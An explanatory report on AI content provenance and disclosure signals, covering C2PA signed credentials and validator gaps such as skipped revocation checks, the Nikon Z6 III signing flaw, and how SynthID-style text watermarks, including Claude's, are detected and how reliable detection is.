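# Why AI provenance and disclosure signals fail when nobody verifies them

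## What provenance and disclosure signals are, and what checking them involves

A provenance signal is information attached to or hidden in a piece of content about how, when or by whom it was made. A disclosure signal is a statement by a maker or operator about a property of a piece of content, an account or an AI model, for example that software runs the account or that the model does poorly in languages other than English. These signals matter because people are bad at recognizing synthetic content by looking or listening. *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), a survey of the field by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites a 2024 study in which people trying to identify synthetic images, audio and video did about as well as chance.

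Neither kind of signal has any effect by itself. A person or program has to check it before relying on it, whether that is a platform, a browser, a journalist or an ordinary reader. If nobody looks at a photograph's record of origin, even a flawless record won't change what readers believe. NIST similarly says that these methods affect society only through the people and organisations that adopt or interact with them.

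### Four kinds of signal

Signed credentials are the most elaborate kind. The main standard for them comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body whose steering committee includes Adobe, the BBC, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Records that follow the standard are known publicly as Content Credentials. In an example from a C2PA explainer, Alice sends Bob a video full of alarming allegations, and Bob wants to know where it came from. The video contains a manifest, a signed record of claims about its origin and edits. Bob opens the video in an application that reads manifests and learns which organisation published it and that nobody has altered it since it was signed.

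Metadata is information stored in a file alongside the content, such as the time of a photograph or the name of the program that last edited it. Anyone who can open a file can generally rewrite or delete its metadata, so metadata alone is weak evidence. A digital signature makes changes detectable. The signer has two linked numbers, called keys, and keeps one private while making the other public. Signing software uses the private key to compute the signature, a string of digits that matches only that exact content and metadata. Anyone with the public key can check the match. The check fails if even one pixel of the image or one word of the metadata changes, and nobody without the private key can compute a new signature that passes.

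A signature that matches a public key doesn't show who owns the key. For that, the checker needs a certificate, a document in which a certificate authority (an organisation that verifies identities) vouches that the key belongs to a named company or product. But as NIST points out, anyone can act as their own certificate authority and produce mathematically correct signatures, so the checker also needs a trust list of the certificate issuers it accepts. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) calls a credential "valid" if the record and the file are intact, which a fraudster with a self-issued certificate can achieve, and "trusted" only if the signer is also on C2PA's list.

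A camera, an editing program or an AI generator writes and signs the manifest. A publisher can add a signed statement of its own identity, according to advice to newsrooms from IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry. Anyone with suitable software can check a file, since checking requires no secrets. A successful check shows that the file and its manifest have not changed since the signing, and that the signer has a certificate from an issuer the checker accepts.

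A watermark, by contrast, is a pattern in the content itself. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes the mechanism for the company's future AI models. After "The weather today was cold and", the words "overcast" and "grey" would work equally well, and the model ordinarily uses a random number to choose between them. With the watermark switched on, the choice depends instead on the few preceding words and a secret key, a piece of data that only the company holds. A reader sees nothing odd, but a detector with the key can measure how closely the text's word choices match the ones the key would have produced. The longer the text, the less likely a close match is to be due to chance.

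Here the model's provider makes the signal, and only someone with the key, or with access to a detector that uses it, can check it. Anthropic says a positive result shows only that Claude was likely involved at some point, and that the test cannot distinguish a letter Claude wrote from one it heavily edited. The test also cannot detect output from other companies' models, which have different keys.

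A signature requires a secret key to create but not to check, so anyone can check it. Most AI watermarks require the secret key for detection too, and NIST warns that publishing it could let anyone add the watermark to any content. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) observe in *From Forensics to Ecosystems* that a signature should break when a document is altered, while an AI watermark should survive considerable editing. They add that watermark detection is statistical, so the detector returns a strength of evidence, whereas a signature passes or fails. Because the two techniques have different weaknesses, some companies use both. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes images that have a signed credential to provide detail and a watermark in case the credential is lost.

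Bot labels are technically much simpler. Someone who runs an account that posts storm warnings, for example, can mark it as automated so that followers know no human is watching it. On Mastodon, a social network of independently run servers, the account holder ticks a box on the profile page, according to the unofficial guide Fedi.Tips' *Why are some accounts marked “Automated” on Mastodon?* On the social network X, the operator also switches the label on, and X's *About automated account labels* explains that this connects the bot to the operator's own human-run account. Bots that developers create through X's programming interface, however, have no password or login and carry a label pointing to the owner, so X does not have to rely on anyone's word that software runs them.

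A follower has almost no way to test a label that the operator applied. The platform is better able to check because it can see how an account connects and posts. A successful check would confirm that software runs the account and, if the label names an owner, identify the owner's account, but it would provide no information about unlabeled accounts.

The last signal is the model card, a document that developers publish with an AI model to describe its uses, limits, training and test results. OpenAI, for instance, lists system cards and model documentation among the resources it gives customers preparing for the EU's AI Act. Suppose a clinic manager wants a tool to summarise patients' notes and reads in the developer's card that the model made few errors on a test set of English-language records. A customer, an outside laboratory or a regulator could check that claim if they had access to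 the same version of the model and the test material. If they repeated the test and got the same score, this would show that the model performs as reported on that test, but the manager would still have to find out whether it performs as well on the clinic's own notes.

### Genuine, true, truthful

People easily confuse whether a signal is genuine, whether its claim is true, and whether the content is truthful. Suppose a camera signs a picture of a flooded street in 2023, and in 2026 someone posts it as a picture of a flood that morning. The signature matches the picture, so the signal is genuine. The camera took the picture on the recorded date, so the signal's claim is true. The post is still false, and cryptography can't detect that.

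A genuine signature can accompany a false claim. NIST likens a signature to notarisation because it shows that the signer attested to the metadata, but the signer may be mistaken or lying. For example, a camera might sign a picture after its built-in AI has altered the scene. A signature can assure readers of who made a claim and whether anyone has tampered with it since, but the claim's accuracy depends on the signer's honesty and competence. Susser and colleagues therefore overstate what a signature does when they write that it can provide assurance that the signed information is accurate. Watermarks can mislead in a similar way. In an attack that NIST describes, somebody changes a few words of watermarked text to something vile, and the detector still finds the original watermark. A reader could then wrongly conclude that the model wrote the vile words.

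Provenance is separate from truthfulness, since an AI-generated chart may have every figure right and an authentic photograph may mislead. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) state that validated provenance does not prove that content is true, and that trust in the content depends on how far the reader trusts the signer. OpenAI similarly warns users of its public checking tool that a positive result does not confirm that a file is accurate, unedited or in its proper context, or identify who made it or why.

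The same questions apply fairly well to the other signals. Someone checking a model card can ask whether the developer issued it, whether other people get the same scores when they run the tests, and whether the summary the model just gave a nurse is correct. Someone checking the storm-warning account can ask who set the label, whether software runs the account, and whether there is a storm.

A checker who finds no signal can usually conclude very little. OpenAI lists several innocent explanations, including that the file predates the signals, that a conversion stripped the metadata, or that an audio clip is too short. C2PA gives mixed advice. It tells organisations to treat content with missing or invalid credentials cautiously, but its explainer answers "Maybe" to whether people should distrust media without credentials, and warns against assuming anything from their absence alone. The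 explainer's advice is better for now, because many honest files have no signal and, as NIST notes, absence is informative only where a signal would normally be present.

### Six steps from signal to decision

C2PA describes a workflow that runs from creation and signing through distribution and verification to presentation, when a badge or icon appears beside the content. A person must then notice the badge and act differently because of it, for example by not forwarding a video. The full sequence has six steps: the signal is made, carried, checked, shown, noticed and acted on.

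The share of items whose outcome changes is the product of six shares:

made × carried × checked × shown × noticed × acted on

Each share after the first is a share of the items that remain from the previous step. "Carried" is the share of marked items that reach the checker with the signal intact, and "checked" is the share of those that someone or something tests. The numbers in this table are invented to show the arithmetic.

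| Step | What has to happen | Starting case | Mark every item | Check every item that arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made | The maker attaches or embeds a signal | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Carried | The signal survives copying, editing and uploading | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Checked | A checker tests it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Shown | The result appears where someone is deciding | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Noticed | That person sees it | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
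| Acted on | The person decides differently | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Outcome changes** | | **2.25%** | **2.5%** | **4.5%** |

In the starting case, 9,000 of 10,000 items get a signal, and 4,500 still have it when they arrive. Checkers test 2,250 of those and display the result for 1,125. People notice 450 of the results and act on 225. Each step retains at least 40% of the items from the step before, but people act on results for only about 2% of the original 10,000. Marking the remaining 1,000 items would lead people to act on 25 more results, while checking every item that arrives with its signal would add 225.

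Raising a step's share from *p* to 1 multiplies the final figure by 1/*p*. Improving a step that already works nine times in ten can therefore raise the total by at most about 11 per cent, while perfecting the weakest step raises it the most. In the invented case, the weakest step is noticing, and perfecting it would lift the result to about 5.6 per cent.

The formula counts every changed outcome, but some will be changes for the worse, because a person who acts on a false claim makes a mistake they might otherwise have avoided. It also assumes that a person acts on the signal. If a platform's software reads the signal and applies a rule automatically, the showing and noticing steps drop out, and far fewer signals are lost along the way. Some signals are also never checked. When an operator switches on a bot label, it goes straight to the reader, who may well act on it with only the operator's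 word that it is accurate.

### Default and on-demand checks

Some checks run only when a person asks for them. According to C2PA, a person usually checks a credential by uploading the file to a public checking page and reading who signed it, when and with what tool. Watermark checks work similarly. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* says anyone can upload an image, video or audio file to a detector for the SynthID watermark, which covers material from Google and partners including OpenAI and NVIDIA.

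A default check is a test that software runs automatically on every item. IPTC gives the example of TikTok, which reads Content Credentials when a user uploads a file and labels the post if they mark the file as AI-generated. A browser extension falls between default and on-demand checks, because a person must choose to install it but it then looks for credentials automatically. Developers can also turn an on-demand tool into a default one. OpenAI opened its checker to other companies' software in July 2026, so a newsroom, for example, could run every incoming picture through it.

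This distinction determines how much content can get checked. An on-demand tool may be free, accurate and open to everyone but still check almost nothing, because someone must doubt a file, know the tool exists, pick the one that covers the right company's products and upload the file. Young and colleagues recommend that platforms validate and display C2PA manifests by default.

Default checking would also change the other shares, though. People who upload a file to a checking page already suspect it, and most of them will presumably read the result, but a default check shows results to people who suspected nothing and were looking at something else. In the invented example, if checking every item cut the share of results that people notice from 0.4 to 0.2, the final figure would be 2.25% again.

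## How a signed credential is validated, and which checks are skipped

Software called a validator runs several tests on a signed credential, but it can skip some and still report that the credential is valid. C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), version 2.3 of the technical specification, describes the tests but doesn't fix their order. Suppose a news editor opens a signed photograph of a flooded street in a validator.

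### From finding the manifest to reporting a result

The validator first looks for the manifest, normally inside the file. If the file has none, C2PA recommends checking elsewhere, such as at a web address in the file's ordinary metadata. A validator that looks only inside the file will report a photograph as unsigned when its record is on a server. Most searches find no manifest. In July 2026, IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, a page of running results from the organisation's image crawler, showed manifests in only 15 of 6,845 images (0.22 per cent).

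The validator then checks the signature. A manifest contains statements, which C2PA calls assertions, about details such as the camera model and any edits. For each assertion, the camera computes a hash, a short string of digits that changes if the assertion changes, and then signs the list of hashes. The validator recomputes the hashes and tests the signature on the list, which exposes any later change to the assertions. Without this test, someone could alter a manifest undetected, as they can with ordinary metadata.

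To rule out self-issued certificates, the validator then traces the certificate to the organisation that issued it, and if necessary to whoever certified that issuer, until it reaches an entry on its trust list. If it never reaches one, it reports the signer as untrusted. C2PA introduced its own trust list in January 2024 for certificates issued to hardware and software, so the editor can learn from the certificate which product signed the picture, but not who took it. Validators may also accept issuers that aren't on C2PA's list, so two working validators can report different results for the same signer.

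These checks don't detect a stolen key. A thief who has copied a camera's private key can make signatures that match, under a genuine certificate from an issuer on the list. The issuer can revoke the certificate, which means cancelling it before it expires, but the validator then has to find out. C2PA uses the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), in which software queries the issuer's server about one certificate. The camera or editing program can do this when it signs and store the response in the manifest. But that response can't reflect a theft the issuer discovers a month later, so someone has to check again.

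The C2PA specification is surprisingly lax about checking whether a certificate has been revoked. Validators must try to determine the certificate's status, but if the manifest contains no usable status information, they may choose whether to query a server, because the query can reveal to an observer which file somebody is checking. A validator that skips the query records a "skipped" code, which C2PA classes as informational and not as a failure. If the issuer offers no way to look up the certificate's status, the validator treats it as not revoked. Under C2PA's definitions, a manifest can be valid as long as no check has found a revocation, so a validator that skips the query can report a picture signed with a stolen key as valid and trusted.

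Certificates also expire, so the validator needs to know when the signing took place. A timestamp is a signed statement from a separate time-stamping authority that the signature existed at a given moment. The validator checks whether the timestamp matches the signature and whether the authority is on a second trust list, for time-stamping authorities. Without these checks, the holder of an expired certificate could invent an earlier date. If the timestamp passes, the validator uses the date of signing, so a picture can remain valid for years after the certificate expires. If the timestamp is missing or faulty, the validator uses today's date, and even a genuine picture fails as soon as the certificate expires.

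The validator still has to check that the manifest belongs to this picture. The camera stored a hash of the file in the manifest, and the validator computes the hash again from the file it received. If the two differ, either somebody changed the file or the manifest came from a different one, and the validator can't distinguish between these cases. Without this check, a hoaxer could attach the flood photograph's genuine manifest to any other image. Signing software may exclude parts of the file from the hash, such as ordinary metadata, in which case the validator adds another informational code.

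Finally, the validator returns its codes, and an application turns them into what the editor sees. C2PA tells applications not to display the contents of an invalid manifest without a warning. That rule doesn't cover a skipped revocation query or a partial hash, since neither makes a manifest invalid. Two applications could therefore show the editor the same reassuring badge even if only one had checked for revocation.

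A validator that runs every check might still miss contrary evidence in the image itself. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) showed in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* that an image can have both a valid manifest asserting human authorship and a watermark identifying it as AI-generated. Both checks pass because neither uses the other's result.

### The 2026 security analysis

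*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough outside examination of C2PA so far. It covers version 2.2 of the specification, version 0.1 of C2PA's conformance programme for certifying products, and a selection of validators. Most of the team work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. One member is from the US National Security Agency, and another, the image-forensics specialist Neal Krawetz, runs a photo-analysis service and has been evaluating C2PA since 2021.

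The team ran signed files, including pictures they took with a Google Pixel 10, through several public validators. They also carried out what they call the first formal-methods analysis of C2PA's core protocols. In such an analysis, researchers write a mathematical model of the messages that pass between the signer, timestamping authority and validator. Software then searches the model for ways an attacker could interfere without the other parties detecting it.

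Golaszewski and colleagues judged C2PA against five goals and, in a short paper that accompanies their study, conclude that it achieves none of them. Two of the goals are C2PA's own. Validators should detect tampering with the credentials and changes to the parts of the file that the hash covers. The team added three more that they consider essential. Signer and validator should agree on the timestamp, conforming validators using the same version and trust lists should agree with each other, and validators should detect a change to any part of the file.

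That verdict is harsher than the one they gave in February, when they wrote in a talk announcement, UMBC Cyber Defense Lab's *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), that C2PA does achieve its limited goal of making tampering with assertions evident. Using their models, they had found strong agreement between signer and validator on everything in the claim except the timestamp. The April verdict describes what happens after a key or a signing device is compromised. It depends on revocation, because a validator that accepts a stolen key will accept whatever the thief signs with it. The February wording is fairer to C2PA in the ordinary case, where the key is safe.

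According to the short paper, many conforming validators don't check revocation properly, and some accept certificates that their issuers have cancelled. Golaszewski and colleagues also dispute C2PA's privacy reasoning. C2PA forbids signing software to use certificate revocation lists, which are complete lists of an issuer's cancelled certificates, on the grounds that they can be large and slow to download. They respond that lists protect privacy much better than individual queries, because someone who downloads the whole list doesn't reveal which certificate they are checking.

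The privacy argument against asking an issuer about a certificate is weak for public checking pages. McCollum (2026), in *Privacy and security challenges of content provenance and authenticity systems*, summarises the study's finding that such pages receive the full file, its provenance metadata, the user's IP address and the time of the check. A user who has already shared all that loses little more privacy if the page also contacts the issuer. The argument is stronger for software that checks files on a journalist's own computer, although McCollum reports that even this kind of tool contacted a server every minute during a session.

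The timestamp problem comes from the way C2PA combines two sound techniques. The timestamp refers to the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers back to the timestamp, so a validator can't tell whether the timestamp is the original. Golaszewski and colleagues altered the timestamp on an image, and validators displayed the new date without warning that it might not be original. An honest timestamping authority stamps only the current time, so a replacement would presumably make a picture look newer than it is, and the editor with the flood photograph could mistake an old flood for this morning's.

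Gaps in file protection have a similar effect. Google's Pixel 10 Pro left the GPS location outside the part of the file that the hash covers. The researchers changed the location, and a conforming validator displayed the false one without detecting the change. C2PA allows such exclusions so that people can remove sensitive details, such as where they live, after taking a picture. This result is consistent with C2PA's guarantee, which covers only the protected part of the file, but a reader who sees a location in a validator's report will naturally assume that the signature covers it. The researchers propose allowing redactions through additional signatures instead.

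Certificate expiry harms honest publishers because their unaltered files can start failing validation. An image from a C2PA pilot run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 but failed in two tools a year later, although nobody had changed the file. By comparison, federal law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. A trusted timestamp is supposed to prevent this, but C2PA makes timestamps optional. Ordinary readers who see a failed result have little reason to suspect an expired certificate, since forgery is the more obvious explanation.

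Finally, the researchers found files that one validator accepted and another rejected, as well as conflicting results about whether AI had made an image. The specification permits some of this disagreement, because a validator has to support only one version and may ignore elements it doesn't recognise. Golaszewski and colleagues' consistency goal applies only to validators with the same version and trust lists, so it also allows for such differences. In version 2.2, however, manifests didn't record which version their makers had followed, which made it hard to tell a legitimate difference from a fault.

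These findings come from selected files and tools, so they show that the failures occur but not how often. The researchers advise against relying on C2PA yet for high-stakes uses such as journalism and legal evidence. That advice is sound if it means not relying on a passed check alone. An editor can still learn from a C2PA check, because a file that fails its hash test deserves a closer look regardless of its revocation status.

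### The Nikon Z6 III

In 2025 Nikon had to revoke its certificates after a photographer found that its Z6 III camera could sign images it hadn't taken. Nikon had added C2PA signing to the camera in a firmware update released on 27 August. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) describes the flaw, which came to light about a week later. The photographer, Adam Horshack, found it in the mode that combines several exposures into one picture. His camera had signed an image from a second Z6 III that had no C2PA certificate. He later got it to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner, and an online validator accepted the result.

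The camera had signed the picture with a genuine certificate, and the file matched its hash. Nobody had stolen a key or broken any cryptography. Every test in the editor's validator would therefore have passed except the revocation check, which could help only after Nikon had cancelled the certificates.

Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service. New users could no longer get certificates, but a camera that already had one could keep signing until its owner connected it to Nikon's cloud service. Around 19 September, Nikon emailed everyone who had registered to say that it would invalidate all the certificates it had issued since the launch. It told customers that the credentials on their pictures were "no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance", which affected honest early users' pictures as well as the pug image. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a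 new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates* reproduces the email in full.

Validators still accepted the pictures. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reported on 22 September that the available tools didn't check revocation by default. When users forced a check, Horshack's pictures failed, so the revocation was evidently in force by then. Horshack thought Nikon had done everything it could, and he asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source validator, to make revocation checking the default.

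The problem was still unresolved months later, when Golaszewski and colleagues put Horshack's signed AI image through two conforming validators. Adobe Inspect reported the signature as valid, and a tool called Verifieddit correctly reported it as invalid, but neither mentioned the revocation.

The researchers date the revocation to November 2025, which is probably a mistake. Nikon's email and the forced checks both point to September. September also fits the researchers' statement that more than six months had passed between the revocation and their test. Their paper is dated 23 April 2026, less than six months after the start of November.

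### What a conforming product has to prove

C2PA had approved both of those validators. Its specification sets requirements for file formats and for the tools that create or verify credentials (C2PA, 2025), and its conformance programme certifies products against that specification. The programme also covers the trust lists for signers and timestamping authorities. A public registry lists the products and certificate issuers that have passed.

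Since version 2.3, the C2PA programme has defined and enforced security levels for signing certificates, according to Young and colleagues, whose employer, Microsoft, co-founded C2PA. A certificate can now indicate how secure the device or program was when it signed. The researchers consider this necessary because an ordinary offline camera can't provide high-confidence provenance without a secure enclave, a protected area of its hardware. They also urge C2PA to update the trusted signer lists regularly after security incidents, but updated lists wouldn't have helped in the Nikon case unless validators used them.

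Golaszewski and colleagues report that certification relies largely on applicants' own statements that they comply, and that C2PA doesn't examine a product's source code or how it functions. They add that the programme sets no security requirements for validators. A buyer therefore can't assume that a validator listed in the registry checks for revoked certificates. This is compatible with Young and colleagues' account, which concerns the certificates that signing products receive.

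Better audits alone would not change that, because the specification lets a validator skip the online query. The Pixel 10 shows the same limit on the signing side. C2PA listed the phone at the highest assurance level, and the UMBC Cyber Defense Lab announcement confirms that it complied with the specification. The phone's first implementation left important metadata out of its signed claims, but an auditor who tested it carefully against the specification would still have had to pass it.

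C2PA doesn't seem to have answered the study publicly, and its news page listed no reply up to 31 July 2026, more than three months after publication. The researchers credit C2PA with adopting some of their suggestions in version 2.3, which came out in January 2026, before the study did. They write that version 2.4, from April, addresses none of their concerns.

Version 2.3 makes the most progress on contradictory results. A manifest can now declare which version of the specification its maker followed, and a validation record can name the trust list used, although C2PA requires neither. The new version also clarifies how validators should handle OCSP responses, but the online query remains optional. Contrary to the researchers' advice, it lets another hashing method use exclusion ranges, which leave parts of a file unprotected. C2PA's announcement emphasized support for live video and additional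 file types.

Developers of validators could fix the revocation problem without waiting for a new version. According to PetaPixel, C2PA's software kit already contained the code for checking revocation in September 2025, and Horshack asked only for a different default setting.

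## How watermarks are detected, and who is able to run the detector

Anyone can download a C2PA validator and set it to check for revocation, as users did with the Nikon pictures. Outsiders have less access to watermark detection, because the company that holds the secret key decides who may run the detector. Readers can now test a picture for several companies' watermarks, but very few people can test text for them.

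### How SynthID-Text works

SynthID-Text is the best-documented watermark for AI text. Google DeepMind published it in *Nature* in 2024, Google uses it in Gemini, and Anthropic says Claude's watermark is a version of it. The method works on tokens, the words or fragments of words that a language model writes one at a time. Before writing each token, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Without a watermark, it then picks one at random according to those probabilities.

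With the watermark, the software draws several candidates for the next token instead of one, using the same probabilities, so a likely token may come up more than once. It then computes a score for each candidate from the secret key, the few preceding tokens and the candidate itself. The scores look random without the key, but anyone who has it can recompute them. In the simplest version, each score is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

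The candidates then enter a knockout tournament. In each pair the higher score wins, and a random choice settles ties. The winners advance through further rounds, with new scores each time, until one candidate remains, and the model outputs it. Adding rounds makes the mark stronger because the key has more influence on the result.

The detector needs the finished text and the key, but not the prompt. It recomputes the tokens' scores and averages them. The average should be about 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text, and the detector reports a watermark if it exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more marked text but also flags more unmarked text by mistake. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) notes that the detector Google released has two thresholds and returns "uncertain" for anything in between.

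A tournament with two candidates and one round shows why predictable text carries a weak mark. Suppose the model considers "overcast" and "grey" equally likely. Half the time it draws the same word twice, so there is nothing to choose between and the winner's score averages 0.5. The other half of the time it draws both words. The winner then scores 0 only if both candidates do, which happens a quarter of the time, so its score averages 0.75. In general:

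average score = 0.5 + 0.25 × D

D is the chance that the two candidates are different words. For "overcast" and "grey", D is 0.5, so the average is 0.625. Anthropic's example of a forced choice is the word after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia". If the model gives "Mathematica" a probability of 99 per cent, the candidates differ only about 2 per cent of the time and the average is 0.505, almost the same as for unmarked text.

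Much computer code is predictable because a different term would often break the program, so it carries a weak watermark. Proofread text also carries a weak watermark, because Claude chooses only the corrections and the writer chose the rest. Susser and colleagues add that pictures, audio and video are easier to watermark than text because the generator has far more freedom in producing them.

Short text is hard to test because chance has more effect on a small sample. In this one-round version, 200 tokens of unmarked text would average more than about 0.58 only 1 per cent of the time. For 400 tokens, the threshold is about 0.56. A detector that allows 1 per cent false positives would therefore miss a marked passage averaging 0.57 at 200 tokens but catch it at 400. Real systems use more rounds, so their figures differ, but they also need a reasonably long passage.

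The tournament doesn't have to change how often the model uses each word. Over many contexts, "overcast" beats "grey" as often as it loses, so each still appears half the time. Nemecek and colleagues call this the non-distortionary configuration. Another configuration gives a stronger signal but changes the probabilities. Even in the non-distortionary configuration, answers to the same prompt become more alike if the key never changes. Software can reduce this effect by varying the seed, the starting value for the random choices.

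Unlike watermark detectors, products such as Pangram judge whether prose sounds like AI. They look for stock phrases and other habits of AI writing, and they need no key. Their false-positive rate depends on how much human and machine writing differ, whereas the operator of a watermark detector can set the rate by choosing a threshold. OpenAI withdrew its own style-based detector in 2023 because of its low accuracy, but that failure is weak evidence about how well a watermark would work.

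### Tests on two open models

No company has released answers to the same prompts with its watermark on and off, so outsiders can't measure what the watermark does to Gemini or Claude. Nemecek and colleagues instead tested Google's open-source implementation of SynthID-Text on two models that anyone can download, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Their results are for the published method, not any company's deployed system, which may have different settings and a better detector.

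Each model answered 500 open-ended questions three times: once with the watermark, once without it using the same seed, and once without it using a different seed. Comparing the two unwatermarked answers showed how much a model's answers vary without watermarking. Before the runs, the researchers decided how small a difference would count as equivalence.

The watermark made no measurable difference to the quality of the prose. Perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for another model to predict, fell by 0.3 per cent on both models, well within the 5 per cent limit. Changing the seed on Llama changed perplexity by 1.5 per cent. An AI judge that wasn't told which answers were watermarked rated most pairs a tie, and the watermarked answers' overall win rates were 50.1 per cent on Gemma and 51.5 per cent on Llama.

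For code, the models attempted 364 programming problems ten times each, and the researchers ran the programs against reference tests. On Gemma, 61.8 per cent of watermarked programs passed, against 61.4 per cent of unmarked ones. On Llama, the watermark lowered the pass rate from 63.8 to 60.7 per cent. This drop is puzzling, because in theory this configuration should not change the quality of each answer. Nemecek and colleagues summarise the loss as at most three percentage points, which is too confident, since their confidence interval for Llama extends to just over five points.

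Detection worked much worse. With the threshold set to flag 1 per cent of unmarked texts, the detector caught 39 per cent of marked prose passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) on both Gemma and Llama. At 400 tokens, it caught 59 per cent on Gemma and 56 per cent on Llama.

Detection on code was only slightly better than chance. The measure used was the probability that a random watermarked text scores higher than a random unmarked one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Full-length prose scored 0.78 on Gemma and 0.82 on Llama, but code scored only 0.55 and 0.57. Between 25 and 31 per cent of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark, so no detector could have told those pairs apart. Most programs were also short, and on Gemma fewer than one in a hundred reached 200 tokens.

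Deployed systems may detect watermarks better than these figures suggest, because the researchers tested two small models and used a simple average of the scores rather than the trained detector that also comes with Google's code. They also tested only English prompts. Still, the watermark had little or no effect on quality, and the detector could hardly find it. This suggests that weak detection is a bigger problem than the damage to Claude's code that people worried about.

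### How often a flag is right

Even when a detector wrongly flags only 1 per cent of unmarked texts, how much to trust a flag also depends on how common marked texts are. Suppose a detector checks 1,000 texts of 200 tokens each and performs as it did in the Nemecek experiments.

| | 100 of 1,000 marked | 10 of 1,000 marked |
|---|---|---|
| Marked texts caught | 39 | about 4 |
| Marked texts missed | 61 | about 6 |
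| Unmarked texts wrongly flagged | 9 | about 10 |
| Share of flags that are right | 81% | 28% |

The detector is the same in both columns. When marked texts are rare, it has more unmarked texts to make mistakes on and fewer marked ones to find. If *b* is the share of texts with the mark, the share of flags that are right is:

0.39*b* / (0.39*b* + 0.01(1 − *b*))

Half of all flags are correct when *b*, the share of texts that carry the mark, is 2.5 per cent. If a teacher expects only about one essay in a hundred to carry the mark, a flagged essay is probably unmarked, unless other evidence suggests that it is marked.

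A detector that catches more marked texts can still wrongly flag just as many unmarked ones. One that found 80 per cent of marked texts, with the same false-positive rate, would catch 8 of the 10 in the second column but still wrongly flag about 10 others. Raising the threshold would reduce those mistakes, but the detector would then miss more marked texts. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints*, a guide to the technology, warns that even a 1 per cent false-positive rate is unlikely to be good enough for many uses, including education. A university that tested 20,000 unmarked essays at that rate would wrongly flag about 200.

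A negative result is weak evidence too. In the first column, 61 of the 952 texts that the detector leaves unflagged are marked. A text with a 10 per cent chance of carrying the mark before the test therefore still has about a 6 per cent chance after a negative result.

All these figures assume that each text is either fully watermarked or not watermarked at all. A letter that a person wrote and Claude partly rewrote fits neither category, and Nemecek and colleagues found few published error rates for such mixed texts. This gap is serious because many people use AI to edit their own writing.

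The same unreliable detector can be more useful for estimating how much of a large collection is marked. Susser and colleagues compare this to testing wastewater for a disease instead of testing individuals. If the detection and false-positive rates are known, an analyst can correct for both:

share marked = (share flagged − 0.01) / (0.39 − 0.01)

In the first column, the detector flags 48 texts in 1,000, and the formula correctly returns 10 per cent. The formula works poorly on small collections if watermarks are rare. With 1,000 texts and a true share of 1 per cent, chance would typically shift the estimate by about one percentage point, so the analyst would need many more texts. An outsider also can't make the correction reliably without the deployed detector's error rates for texts of that length and type.

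### Claude's text watermark

Anthropic announced its text watermark on a help page that it updated on 10 August 2026, according to PPC Land's *Claude text gains invisible watermarks across 5 Anthropic products*. The EU's marking requirement had taken effect eight days earlier. New Claude models would mark their text everywhere, and users would not be able to switch the watermark off. Anthropic later said it had no durable way to limit the marking to one region.

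Anthropic announced that it would mark Claude's text and files before it released any tool for detecting the marks. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code*, reported on 11 August that Anthropic had not yet published its detection tools or explained its method. 404 Media recalls in *Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All* that it had to speculate about whether Anthropic would use invisible characters or metadata. Anthropic published its explanation on 14 August and promised a detection service "soon".

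By then many users were angry. Nemecek and colleagues describe online discussions with thousands of participants and press reports of people cancelling their subscriptions. A tool on the code-sharing site GitHub that claimed to remove the watermark collected more than 10,000 stars, the site's form of bookmark, within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

People made four main complaints about the watermark: that it made Claude's output worse, that it secretly identified users, that anyone could remove it, and that nobody could escape it. The last two contradict each other. 404 Media objected that AI companies treat words as interchangeable, but this criticism applies equally to Claude without a watermark, which already used a random number to choose between words like "overcast" and "grey".

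Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that communications teams could give a human-written press release an AI signature by using Claude to clean up, translate or format it. The warning is right about translation, because Claude chooses every word. The risk is much smaller for light proofreading. Anthropic says a few corrections may leave too little of a mark to detect, although its help page also lists proofreading among the uses that can produce marked text.

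Anthropic denied that the watermark had any practical effect on quality. It cited internal tests and Google's comparison of user ratings for marked and unmarked Gemini answers. Nemecek and colleagues point out that Google ran that comparison itself, on nearly 20 million responses, and published only aggregate results. Their own experiments support Anthropic's claim about prose, but only for the published method. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how strongly it applies the watermark or whether it turns the watermark off when text passes some level of predictability.

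Anyone can check one of Anthropic's claims directly by inspecting Claude's text for hidden characters and counting the tokens they pay for. Both checks supported Anthropic's account.

The privacy claim is much harder to test. Anthropic says the watermark contains nothing that identifies a user, and the published method adds no such information. But a company could give each customer a different key and identify which customer a text came from by checking which key matched. From outside, this would look the same as using one key for everyone. There is no evidence that Anthropic does this, but it can't prove otherwise without letting an auditor examine how it manages its keys.

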